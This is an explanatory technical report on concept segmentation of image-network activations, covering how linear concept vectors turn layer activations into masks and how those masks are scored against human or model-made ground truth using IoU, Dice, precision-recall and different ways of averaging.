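# Concept segmentation from neural network activations: making the maps and judging them against ground truth

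## What a concept segmentation is and what it is used for

Concept segmentation is a way of inspecting a trained image network. It takes the numbers that the network computes at some stage between picture and answer, turns them into a region of the picture, and compares that region with one that a person has marked as showing a concept, such as a car, a wheel, wood or the colour red. A close match means that the numbers at that stage hold enough information to locate the concept. Within explainable AI, researchers call the technique post-hoc because it examines the network after training and leaves it unchanged, and supervised because a person picks the concept in advance and supplies marked examples.

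### Layers, channels and activation pixels

An image network is a chain of layers. The first layer computes on the image's pixels, and each later layer computes on the output of earlier ones. In a convolutional network, the type for which researchers first developed concept segmentation, a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly the input matches each filter at each position. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, which papers also call a "filter" or "unit". A layer's channels, stacked together, form its activation map for that image. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier common in this literature, has 256 channels.

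Each channel of an activation map looks like a small, coarse grey picture, bright where the filter matched. Reading one grid position across all the channels gives a list of 256 numbers, called an activation pixel by analogy with an image pixel, which has three numbers for red, green and blue. Concept segmentation decides whether each activation pixel belongs to the concept.

Such decisions form a region of the picture only if each grid position corresponds to a place in the picture. In a convolutional network, it roughly does. Each filter covers a small window of its input, so a number in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring image pixels, a number in the second layer depends on a few neighbouring numbers in the first, and so on. The part of the image that can affect a given position is its receptive field. Two layers of 3×3 filters that move one position at a time give a receptive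 field of 5×5 pixels. Filters that move in larger steps produce a coarser grid and widen the receptive field faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives general formulas for the size and centre of these fields. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it gives a spacing of 32 image pixels between the centres of neighbouring positions in the final grid, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 7 positions wide.

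The correspondence is only rough, because the same calculation gives ResNet-50 a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of that image, so every position in the final grid formally depends on the whole picture. It still holds approximately because pixels near the centre of the receptive field reach a position through more paths in the network than outlying pixels do, and so have more influence on it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, for simplified networks, this influence falls off from the centre approximately like a Gaussian. The width of the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the formal receptive field grows in proportion to that number. They also observed that this region can widen during training, so the simplified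 theory is a better guide to its shape than to its exact size.

Vision transformers, the other main type of image network, cut the image into square patches and pass one vector per patch, called a token, through all their layers. Arranging the tokens in the order of the patches gives an activation map, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) uses transformers in this way. Tokens mostly keep their location through the layers, even though each can draw on every other token. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared single tokens of the final block with the input patches and found the strongest similarity at the token's own position, whereas positions in a late ResNet layer were similar to a large area of the image. The last transformer layer may still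 be less reliable for locating concepts than that result suggests. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patches stay local through the deep layers but that the final layer mixes them. Classification from a single patch of that layer was right for 75.75% of the validation images on average, which would be unlikely if each patch described only its own part of the image.

### From activation map to score

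The usual recipe runs as follows.

1. Feed the image to the network and keep the activation map of the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each channel by a weight and add the weighted channels together, which leaves a single grid.
3. Enlarge this grid to the size of the image, normally by bilinear interpolation (values between grid positions are weighted averages of their neighbours).
4. Pass every value through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
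5. Keep the image pixels whose value exceeds 0.5. These form the predicted mask.
6. Compare the predicted mask with the ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the annotator marked.

The list of weights in step 2 is the concept vector. At each grid position, step 2 takes the dot product of the concept vector with the activation pixel there, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_C·a_C for a layer with C channels. In code, this is a 1×1 convolution with one output. The details vary between papers. For example, *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings (2021)* adds a constant to the sum before the enlargement. The weighted sum and the interpolation can be done in either order with the same result because both are linear, but summing the channels first takes less computation because only one grid has to be enlarged instead of hundreds.

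For step 6 nearly everyone uses intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one of the masks)

It is 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they do not touch. Pixels outside both masks do not enter into it, so a large empty background cannot inflate the score. (With many images there is a further choice, between pooling the pixel counts and averaging the scores.)

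A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the layer has two channels and the grid has two rows and two columns. The image is the same size as the grid, so step 3 is unnecessary, and the concept fills the top row.

| Position | In the concept? | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 | Sigmoid of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
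| Top right | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Bottom left | no | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Bottom right | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive. The concept vector (1, 0), which uses only channel 1, therefore marks both top positions and the bottom left. Two of these three positions are correct and none is missing, so the IoU is 2/3. Channel 2 alone marks the top left and the bottom left. This mask shares one position with the ground truth, and together they cover three, so the IoU is 1/3. The concept vector (1, −1) subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and marks only the top row, so its IoU is 1.

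No cut-off on channel 1 alone could separate the concept from the rest of the image, because the channel has the value 2 both at the top right, inside the concept, and at the bottom left, outside it. Channel 2 is a bad detector of the concept, but it helps here because a high value is evidence against the concept. In a real network, channel 1 might respond to wheels of any kind and channel 2 mostly to bicycles, so subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 would pick out the wheels of cars.

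The activation pixel at the bottom right position is all zeros, so without an added constant its weighted sum is zero whatever the weights, and its sigmoid is exactly 0.5. A rule of "0.5 or more" would have included this position and cut the IoU of the best vector from 1 to 2/3. Testing whether the weighted sum is positive would give the same mask without the sigmoid, but the sigmoid helps in finding the weights, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec*. The weights in this example came from inspection. In practice, an optimiser adjusts them until the sigmoid values on annotated images approach the ground-truth masks, and the result is judged by its score on images that the optimiser did not use.

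### What question the map answers

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) test whether a layer encodes enough information about a concept by checking whether a simple classifier, given only the layer's output, can predict where the concept is. If it can, the layer encodes the concept. The IoU measures how accurate the prediction is, the predicted mask shows the concept's location, and the concept vector records which channels contribute. A low score is harder to interpret because, as Schwalbe and colleagues note, the result depends on the annotated examples as well as on the network, so poor examples can make a concept look absent.

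Concept segmentation has a different aim from a segmentation model, although the output looks the same. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. The paper calls this task "promptable concept segmentation", but it differs from concept segmentation as this report uses the term. SAM 3 was trained to produce good masks, using high-quality data with 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. In concept segmentation, the network under study was usually trained for another task, such as naming the main object in a photograph. It stays unchanged, and the only new parameters are the weights, 256 of them for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If the mask is bad despite good examples, that is a finding about the network rather than a fault to repair, as it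 would be in SAM 3. A segmentation model is the better choice when the goal is simply accurate outlines.

Saliency maps are more similar to concept maps. They also lay a heat map over the input, but they show which parts of the image drove one particular output. When a network labels a photograph of a fox in a field "fox", the saliency map for that label may highlight the grass if the grass contributed to the output. A concept map for "fox" should cover the fox, and one can make a map for "grass" or "ear" from the same activation map even if the network has no output with that name. Mikriukov and colleagues write that feature-importance methods explain a single output but do not show what knowledge the intermediate layers encode.

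A concept can also be present in a layer without playing any part in the network's decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts (2023)* raises this objection to the earliest method of the family, because overlap between a channel and a concept does not show whether removing the channel would change how the network deals with the concept. The objection is sound and applies equally to weighted sums of channels. IoU is evidence that a layer contains information about the concept, but an intervention on the network is needed for evidence that the network uses it.

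A concept segmentation shows where in an image the evidence for a concept lies, while a classifier on the whole activation map only predicts whether the image contains the concept. An experiment in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows why the location is useful. For each of 148 concepts, the researchers trained a yes-or-no classifier on the activations of ResNet-50. They then collected images without the concept that this classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with those images as its positive examples. Although the second classifier was trained without any true examples of the concept, it detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. Much of what such classifiers detect is evidently things that often appear with the concept, such as a stable or meadow with a horse, and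 the accuracy figure doesn't reveal this. On a map, a "horse" region that spreads over the meadow is visible and lowers the IoU. A map doesn't fully solve the problem, because a concept vector can still use the surroundings to find the object.

### Why the map is linear

Restricting the classifier to a weighted sum limits how much it can learn about the concept on its own. A deep decoder with millions of parameters would surely produce better masks, but it would produce them from almost anything. Even the raw image contains enough information to mark the concept, since the annotators worked from the image alone. Schwalbe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input to its output. An unrestricted decoder attached to it could learn to segment cars, and the test would count the copying network as encoding "car" even though the decoder had learned to do the segmentation.

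Restricting the decoder makes the score depend more on what the network has computed. On the copying network, the linear rule can only weigh the red, green and blue values of one pixel at a time, so it could find reddish pixels but would fail to find cars. If the same rule finds cars from a deep layer, the earlier layers must have largely separated cars from everything else. A high score therefore means that the concept is *linearly* available at single positions of the layer, which is a stronger claim than that the layer contains the information in some form.

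A second benefit is that concepts in the same layer can be compared. The rule draws a flat boundary through the space of activation pixels, and the concept vector is perpendicular to it, pointing to the concept's side. In the toy case, the boundary is the line on which both channels are equal. Every concept in a layer gets a vector with the same number of entries, so one can compare "bus" with "truck" by the angle or distance between their vectors, which one can't do with two decoders that each have millions of parameters.

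A linear classifier may miss a concept that is present because no flat boundary can separate it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list this as one reason such a classifier can fail and the concept's absence as another, and the failure looks the same in both cases. Other researchers have used non-linear decoders, with good results according to Schwalbe and colleagues. The choice is a convention about how much the decoder may help in extracting the concept, and linear maps have become the more common choice mainly because people can interpret and compare them.

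### Uses, and the line of work

Much of the demand comes from automated driving, where engineers need to check what a perception network has learned before they rely on it. Large animals seldom stand on roads in training photographs, so a network might encode "animal" partly through vegetation and miss an animal crossing the road. Schwalbe and colleagues tested for this by cutting objects out of their photographs, placing them against other backgrounds and segmenting the concept again. Across more than 50 concepts and seven networks, they found that results often depended on the background and were worse on road scenes. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* examines whether the encoding of body parts stays consistent when their size in the image changes.

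A second use is to find concepts that a network confuses. Mikriukov and colleagues compared concept vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" in DETR, an object detector, and found that they overlap. Elsewhere, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and capybaras with bears. Some of this overlap comes from the annotations, as when the same vehicle is labelled both "car" and "truck", so the method is also useful for cleaning datasets. The same vectors can be used to find sub-concepts, such as near and distant cars, and images that are unusual for their concept. *ConceptScope (2025)* uses concept maps to study the data itself, and uses a concept's location in the image to separate the object that a dataset is about from the context that often appears with it.

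The methods behind these applications developed in a few steps. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as a candidate segmentation of every concept in a large annotated dataset and scored the matches by IoU. Fong and Vedaldi replaced the single channel with a learned weighting of all channels, using one vector per concept for the whole dataset, and found that the combination segments concepts better on average. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Mikriukov and colleagues then trained a separate vector on each image, because a single vector for all cars, for example, averages out the differences between them.

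## Preparing the masks, the layer and the resolution

Before fitting any weights, one has to choose which masks to use as ground truth, which layer to take activations from, and at what resolution to compare the map with the mask. Each choice can limit how high a score any concept vector can reach.

### What the annotated datasets label

Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden dataset from five older collections to test single channels (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). Its six categories differ considerably in size and precision.

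| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 | pixels |

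(The paper gives a total of 1,197 classes. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words occur in several categories.)

The last column matters most for concept maps. A texture label covers the whole picture, so the mask for "striped" includes any plain background. If only half the picture is striped, a map that correctly marks that half gets an IoU of 0.5, while a map that marks everything gets 1. Scores for textures and scenes are therefore poor measures of how well a map locates a concept.

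A pixel in Broden can have several labels at once. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms and dropped labels with fewer than 10 examples. They also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "front", so Broden cannot be used to test whether a network separates left legs from right ones.

An image can contain a concept that nobody labelled. A photograph from the materials collection may well show a chair that nobody outlined, and a correct map of that chair would count as an error. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring a concept only on images that have at least one label from its category. Broden also lacks labels for some concepts. Human raters described one channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise places as detecting "horizontal lines", but the best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

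Other datasets cover less but are simpler to use. ADE20K, the source of many Broden labels, outlines objects and parts throughout a scene. MS COCO and Pascal VOC outline only whole objects, of 80 and 20 kinds respectively, so testing "wheel" or "wood" requires an extension such as Pascal-Part or COCO-Stuff. ImageNet-S adds object masks to ImageNet images, which suits classifiers trained on ImageNet, but it has no parts or materials either.

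Scores from different datasets are not comparable, even for the same layer. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted one vector per image at a layer of the object detector DETR and got a mean IoU of 0.75 on COCO, 0.81 on Pascal VOC and 0.91 on a set of capybara photographs. COCO has many small objects in cluttered scenes, whereas the capybaras mostly appear close up.

### When there are only bounding boxes

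In medical images, the annotation is often a box around a finding. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, searched chest X-ray networks for channels that detect diseases. They used the boxes in the NIH ChestX-ray8 dataset for eight pathologies, and added a COVID-19 dataset with outlines of pathologies, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus.

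When the ground truth is a bounding box, a map that traces the concept exactly gets an IoU equal to the share of the box that the concept fills. An oval finding that touches all four sides fills π/4 of its box, so an exact map of it gets 0.79. A blurred map that fills the whole box gets 1, so boxes favour imprecise maps. Boxes also make scores hard to compare across concepts when some concepts have boxes and others have outlines.

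Boxes distort comparisons between networks less than they distort absolute scores. Khakzar and colleagues found 100 concept detectors in a network whose training gave extra weight to rare diseases and 65 in the same network trained without the weighting. Both networks were scored against the same boxes, so much of the distortion should cancel out, unless one network produces blurrier maps. Someone who needs absolute scores could outline a few dozen findings by hand and measure how much of its box each finding fills.

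### Masks made by a model

If no masks exist, a segmentation model can draw them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such masks to find compositional explanations for single channels. Each explanation is a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose combined mask best overlaps the places where the channel's values fall in a certain range.

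The user writes lists of concepts, for example one for objects and another for colours. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which accepts any words as categories, gives each pixel the most likely concept from each list. The software turns the result into one mask per concept and searches for the best formula of up to three concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. Because each pixel gets exactly one concept per list, "bird" and "wing" have to go in separate lists for a pixel to be labelled as both. Most of the segmentation models tested have no "background" option, so a pixel whose true concept isn't on the list usually gets the closest one that is.

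To compare these masks with human ones, La Rosa and Gilpin explained the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using images from ADE20K. They divided each channel's values into five ranges and computed the formulas once with the human masks and once with masks from a model called CAT-Seg.

| Range of channel values | IoU, human masks | IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Labels in common |
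|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

(The value 0.105 comes from the detailed results in an earlier version of the paper, because the later version repeats the second range's figures in the third row.)

The IoU columns support the paper's conclusion that the quality of the explanations does not noticeably degrade. But IoU measures how well a channel matches the masks, not whether the masks are right. The last column is closer to a test of agreement, and it is less reassuring. In the highest range, which usually matters most for finding out what a channel detects, almost half of the labels differ while the IoU hardly changes.

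Many of the differences are harmless. For one channel, the human masks led to "CD player" and the model's masks to "video player", probably for the same kind of device. Others are clear errors, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. In some cases neither set of masks had a suitable word. One channel seemed to detect shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label, so both approaches produced related concepts such as "trade name". Adding the missing words and regenerating the masks gave a higher IoU. Doing the same with human masks would have required a new round of annotation. A hundred people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for alignment with the highlighted regions, and both versions averaged 3.53.

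Model-made masks seem most useful when the only human masks available are on images unrelated to the network's task. For a network that classifies bird species, the researchers had no suitable human masks for the bird photographs, so they tried the human-masked images in ADE20K instead. Some channels were then labelled as detectors of "pool table" or "car", which are irrelevant to classifying birds. With CAT-Seg masks on the bird photographs, the mean IoU in the highest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077, and raters' scores for relevance rose from 1.51 to 4.30.

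The main danger is that the segmentation model and the network under study make the same mistakes, which makes the network look better than it is. Suppose a train covers 100 pixels, and both also mark the same 50 pixels of rail. The network's predicted mask then matches the model-made mask exactly and gets an IoU of 1, although its IoU with the true outline is only 100/150, or 0.67. Independent errors make the network look worse than it is. If only the segmentation model includes the rails and the network's mask is perfect, the IoU is 0.67 when it should be 1.

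Shared errors are plausible when two models have similar training. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, the earlier version of the paper, La Rosa and Gilpin compared six segmentation models, two of which used the same backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) and were both trained on COCO. In the highest range, these two scored 0.064 and 0.065, while the other four scored between 0.075 and 0.082. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that the two recognise the same masks. Similar averages don't prove that, but they are a good reason not to grade a COCO-trained detector with a COCO-trained segmentation model.

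A newer model such as SAM 3 may well produce better masks than CAT-Seg. But even masks that agree closely with human annotations on average might not be reliable ground truth, because the remaining errors could be ones the network also makes. The safest check is to outline each concept by hand in a sample of images, score the segmentation model against those outlines, and see whether its errors fall on the same pixels as the network's.

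### Choosing the layer

Recognising a colour takes a very small window of the image and recognising a horse takes a large one, so one would expect early layers to carry colours and late layers to carry objects. Zhou and colleagues counted the channels in AlexNet that match each kind of concept. From the first convolutional layer to the fifth, colour detectors fall from 36 of 96 channels to 12 of 256, and object detectors rise from 2 to 114.

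Textures fit the rule less well. They make up 17% to 21% of the channels in each of the first four layers and drop to 9% only in the fifth. The counts are a reasonable guide to which layer to try first, but they understate what a layer contains, because each channel gets only its best label and a weighted sum of many channels may detect a colour that no single channel does.

The last layer is often not the best one for segmenting objects. When Mikriukov and colleagues fitted one vector per COCO image, the mean IoU in EfficientNet, a small convolutional classifier, fell from 0.65 in a middle layer to 0.54 in the last layer they tested. In a standard vision transformer (ViT), it fell from 0.66 to 0.52. They note that grids get coarser with depth and that classification requires little information about location. They add that these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whose pictures centre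 on an object, so their deeper layers may ignore smaller features. The ViT's grid stays the same size throughout, so a coarser grid can't explain its drop.

The best layer also depends on how many images share a vector. With a single vector for the whole dataset, EfficientNet's IoU rises over the same stretch, from 0.40 to 0.53. Similarly, DETR's IoU falls from 0.75 to 0.64 with one vector per image but rises from 0.45 to 0.59 with a shared one. This is probably because deep layers represent different cars more similarly, which helps a shared vector, while earlier layers have details that suit a vector made for one image. It makes sense to try a few depths with the kind of vector one intends to use.

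Some layers do badly because of the network's architecture. SWIN is a transformer that computes attention only within small windows of the image and merges them in deeper layers. Its three shallowest tested layers reached an IoU of 0.03, 0.37 and 0.31 on COCO, against 0.61 and 0.55 for the two deeper ones. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that parts of an object end up in different windows, where the same channel may stand for different combinations of features, so no single list of weights fits every window. An ordinary ViT has no such windows, and its early layers work well.

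In YOLOv5, a convolutional object detector, the weak layer is 9.cv2.conv at the end of the backbone, with an IoU of 0.54 on COCO. No layer in the network has a coarser grid, earlier blocks bypass it through shortcuts, and it mainly serves the part of the detector that looks for very large objects, which are rare in COCO. The coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, because block 8 has an equally coarse one in the standard YOLOv5 design and reaches 0.67. Object size clearly matters, since the same layer reaches 0.78 on the close-up capybaras.

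### Turning transformer tokens into a grid

A vision transformer (ViT) flattens its grid of image patches into a list of tokens, so making an activation map requires putting the tokens back into a grid. A ViT that cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches has 14 rows of 14 patches, and therefore 196 patch tokens. Counting from 0, patch token k goes in the row given by k divided by 14, rounded down, and the column given by the remainder. For example, token 30 goes in row 2, column 2.

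Many ViTs put an extra "class" token at the front of the token list. It gathers information for the final output and doesn't correspond to any location in the image. Mikriukov and colleagues remove such tokens first. Leaving the class token in would shift every patch by one position, and the map might still look plausible enough for the error to go unnoticed.

The procedure requires one token per patch. It works for DETR's encoder, but the decoder outputs one vector per *object query*, a learned slot for a possible object. These vectors have no fixed positions in the image, so they can't be rearranged into an activation map.

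### How small a concept the grid can show

Suppose each grid position stands for a cell of 32×32 image pixels, and a 20×20-pixel concept lies entirely within one cell. If we enlarge the grid by copying each value across its cell, the predicted mask can contain the whole cell or none of it. The best possible mask has 400 correct pixels out of 1,024, so the IoU can't exceed about 0.39, however well the network recognises the concept.

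The best possible IoU also depends on the concept's position. If the same concept sits on a corner where four cells meet, with a quarter of it in each, the best mask consists of all four cells and its IoU is 400/4,096, or about 0.10. Large concepts lose much less. A square 320 pixels wide that is offset from the grid by half a cell in both directions can still reach 0.84.

Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the grid, softens this limit because the edge of the mask can run through the middle of a cell. If the 20×20 concept sits at the centre of its cell, and the weighted sum is +1 there and −1 in all the neighbouring cells, the region above zero is a rounded patch with an IoU of about 0.63. Reaching that IoU requires suitable values from the network, and a concept near the edge of a cell is harder to match.

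One can estimate the ceiling for any concept and layer from the masks alone:

1. Shrink the ground-truth mask to the size of the layer's grid by averaging, so that each cell holds the fraction of its area that the concept covers.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size with the same interpolation as for the concept maps.
3. Apply a cut-off and compute the IoU with the original mask.
4. Repeat the third step with other cut-offs and keep the best result.

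Trying several cut-offs is important because a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would erase the 20×20 concept, which covers 39% of its cell, and give a ceiling of 0. This procedure finds the exact maximum when the enlargement copies whole cells, but only estimates it with bilinear interpolation, because other grid values might produce a better outline.

If the ceiling is 0.39, a network with an IoU of 0.35 locates the concept about as well as the grid allows, and improvement is most likely to come from a layer with a finer grid. The same IoU under a ceiling of 0.9 is low because of the layer or the vector.

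### Choosing the working size

The grid and the mask must be the same size to be compared, but that size can differ from the image's. Smaller sizes take less computation, since 200×200 has 16 times as many pixels as 50×50. Mikriukov and colleagues tested four sizes on 950 samples from COCO, 50 from each of 19 categories, with one vector per image. They counted a fit as failed if its IoU was 0. The table gives the failure rate for four layers, with the mean IoU in brackets.

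| Model and layer | 50×50 | 100×100 | 150×150 | 200×200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, backbone | 8.4% (0.72) | 0.9% (0.77) | 0.3% (0.79) | 0.0% (0.79) |
| ViT, last tested layer | 15.6% (0.52) | 10.2% (0.55) | 7.3% (0.56) | 4.2% (0.57) |
| YOLOv5, 9.cv2.conv | 51.8% (0.37) | 22.2% (0.55) | 11.7% (0.60) | 6.5% (0.62) |
| SWIN, third tested layer | 87.7% (0.07) | 47.6% (0.35) | 23.0% (0.51) | 7.8% (0.60) |

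The researchers attribute most of the problems at 50×50 to small objects. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, each pixel of the shrunken mask covers a width of almost 13 original pixels, so the mask of a distant bird can vanish, and then no vector can score above 0.

However, vanished masks can explain only a few of the failures. A vanished mask should cause a failure in every layer of every network, but one layer of MobileNetV3, another small classifier, failed on just 0.3% of the samples at 50×50. If all the networks got the same samples, at most about three of the 950 masks had vanished. Perhaps masks more often shrink to a few pixels, and whether the fit detects those pixels depends on the layer and on details such as the starting weights.

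The SWIN row also weakens the explanation based on windows. The third layer reaches 0.60 at 200×200 with the network unchanged, so much of its poor result at 100×100 came from the fitting. The shallowest SWIN layer still fails on 71.7% of the samples at 200×200, and the windows remain a plausible cause of those failures.

Leaving failed images out of the average would make the comparison more misleading. The means evidently count failures as 0, so for the YOLOv5 layer the successful fits average about 0.77 at 50×50 and 0.66 at 200×200. The coarse setting scores higher here only because its average excludes the difficult images.

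Mikriukov and colleagues chose 100×100 as the best compromise between computation and quality, which seems right for most of the layers they tested. For small concepts, or for a layer with many failures, 200×200 is worth trying before concluding that the network doesn't encode the concept.

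## Computing the score against ground truth

Once the predicted and ground-truth masks are the same size, scoring an image takes three counts: the number of pixels in the ground truth (G), in the prediction (P) and in both (S).

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | S / (G + P − S) | covering the concept without spilling over its edge |
| Dice, also called F1 | 2S / (G + P) | the same, on a more generous scale |
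| Pixel precision | S / P | marking nothing outside the concept |
| Pixel recall | S / G | leaving no part of the concept out |
| Average precision | sum over all cut-offs, see below | giving concept pixels higher values than other pixels |

A bad map can still have high precision or high recall. A map that marks only ten pixels in the middle of a horse has a precision of 1, and a map that marks the whole photograph has a recall of 1. Together, the two measures show why an IoU is low. Low precision means the map includes some of the surroundings, and low recall means it misses part of the object.

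*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proves that Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank a set of masks in the same order. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1 (an IoU of 0.25 is a Dice of 0.40), which matters when comparing a paper that reports Dice with one that reports IoU.

The conversion between IoU and Dice does not hold for averages over images. Suppose one map gets an IoU of 0.5 on both of two images, and another gets 0.95 and 0.10. The second map has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.50) but the lower mean Dice (0.58 against 0.67). Converting a published mean therefore requires the score of every image.

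Average precision uses the values of the map before any cut-off. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), which deals with models that learn to locate objects from image labels alone, applies it to pixels. One lowers the cut-off step by step from the highest value in the map to the lowest. At each step one multiplies the precision by the amount that recall has just gained, and then adds up the products:

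AP = Σ precision(t) × [recall(t) − recall(previous t)]

In the four-position example from the first section, channel 1 has the values 3 and 2 inside the concept and 2 and 0 outside it. A cut-off of 3 marks one position, correctly, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. A cut-off of 2 adds one correct and one wrong position, so precision drops to 2/3 and recall rises to 1. The average precision is 1 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.83. Channel 2 gets 0.5, the same as a map with one value everywhere, and the difference of the two channels gets 1. Only the order of the values matters, so adding a constant to every value or applying the sigmoid to every value does not change the score.

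### From single images to a dataset

Most of the confusion about published scores comes from the next step, which combines the results from many images into a single number. For example, image A might show a large object and image B a small one.

| | Concept pixels | Predicted | Shared | In either | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,400 | 3,600 | 4,800 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
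| B | 100 | 300 | 80 | 320 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| A and B pooled | 4,100 | 4,700 | 3,680 | 5,120 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Pooled IoU sums the intersection and union counts over all images before dividing, which gives 3,680/5,120, or 0.72. Mean per-image IoU averages the scores of the individual images, which gives 0.50 for the same masks. Pooling weights every pixel equally, so A almost entirely determines the result, while the mean gives each image the same weight.

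The difference grows when the map fails on small objects. If all 300 predicted pixels in B had missed the concept, the pooled IoU would have fallen only from 0.72 to 0.69, but the mean would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. Similarly, if a map for a pedestrian concept misses the distant pedestrians, the pooled IoU may barely drop. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) criticises pooled IoU for this bias towards large objects and recommends also reporting finer-grained averages and worst-case scores, especially in safety-critical applications.

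*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* seems to claim the opposite, that pooled IoU penalises errors on small objects more. Both claims are correct, but they apply to different comparisons. A mask that overshoots a 10×10 object by two pixels on every side has an IoU of 0.51, while the same overshoot on a 100×100 object gives 0.92. A test set of small objects will therefore score lower than a test set of large ones, even if the outlines are equally careful. In a test set that mixes sizes, however, small objects have little effect on the pooled score.

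A third image, C, doesn't contain the concept, but the map marks 500 pixels in it anyway. Adding C lowers the pooled IoU to 3,680/5,620, or 0.65, because the false pixels enter the union. The mean falls to 0.33 if C counts as zero and stays at 0.50 if C is excluded.

Counting C as zero in the mean penalizes one false pixel as much as 500, while leaving it out hides false alarms. When the map correctly marks nothing, the IoU is 0/0. Some software returns 1 for this, so a map that never marks anything scores 0.9 on a dataset in which nine images out of ten lack the concept, and the convention can affect the score more than the network does. It seems cleanest to average the IoU over images that contain the concept, and to report separately how often the map marks something in the others.

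Pooled IoU has no such gap in its definition, but it depends on how many images without the concept the test set includes. If the example had ten images like C instead of one, the pooled score would be 0.36.

A third way of aggregating is between the two. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* pools within each batch of images and then averages over the batches. This saves memory, but the result depends on which images are in the same batch. The score is 0.36 if A and B share a batch and C is in another, 0.42 if B and C share one, and 0.46 if A and C do. Using large batches of randomly ordered images reduces this dependence.

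A paper on many concepts usually averages once more, over concepts, so that a common concept doesn't outweigh a rare one. A reader can interpret the final figure only if the paper states the following:

- whether it pools pixels, averages images or averages batches, and whether it then averages over concepts;
- whether images without the concept take part, how many there are, and what an empty prediction on them scores;
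- the size at which it compares the masks, since small concepts can vanish at a coarse one;
- the cut-off, and which images it used to choose it.

### Choosing the cut-off

The usual recipe cuts the sigmoid values at 0.5. This looks like the natural choice, but it isn't generally the one that maximises IoU. Suppose the values are calibrated, so that among pixels with the value 0.3, for example, 30% belong to the concept. Adding n more pixels to the predicted mask, of which a fraction p belong to the concept, adds pn pixels to the intersection. It adds only (1 − p)n to the union, because the union already contained the concept pixels. The pooled IoU therefore rises if

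p / (1 − p) > IoU, or equivalently p > IoU / (1 + IoU).

If the IoU is 0.5, any pixel with a value above 1/3 is worth adding. At an IoU of 0.25, the cut-off is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 is best only for a perfect map and is much too strict for weak maps.

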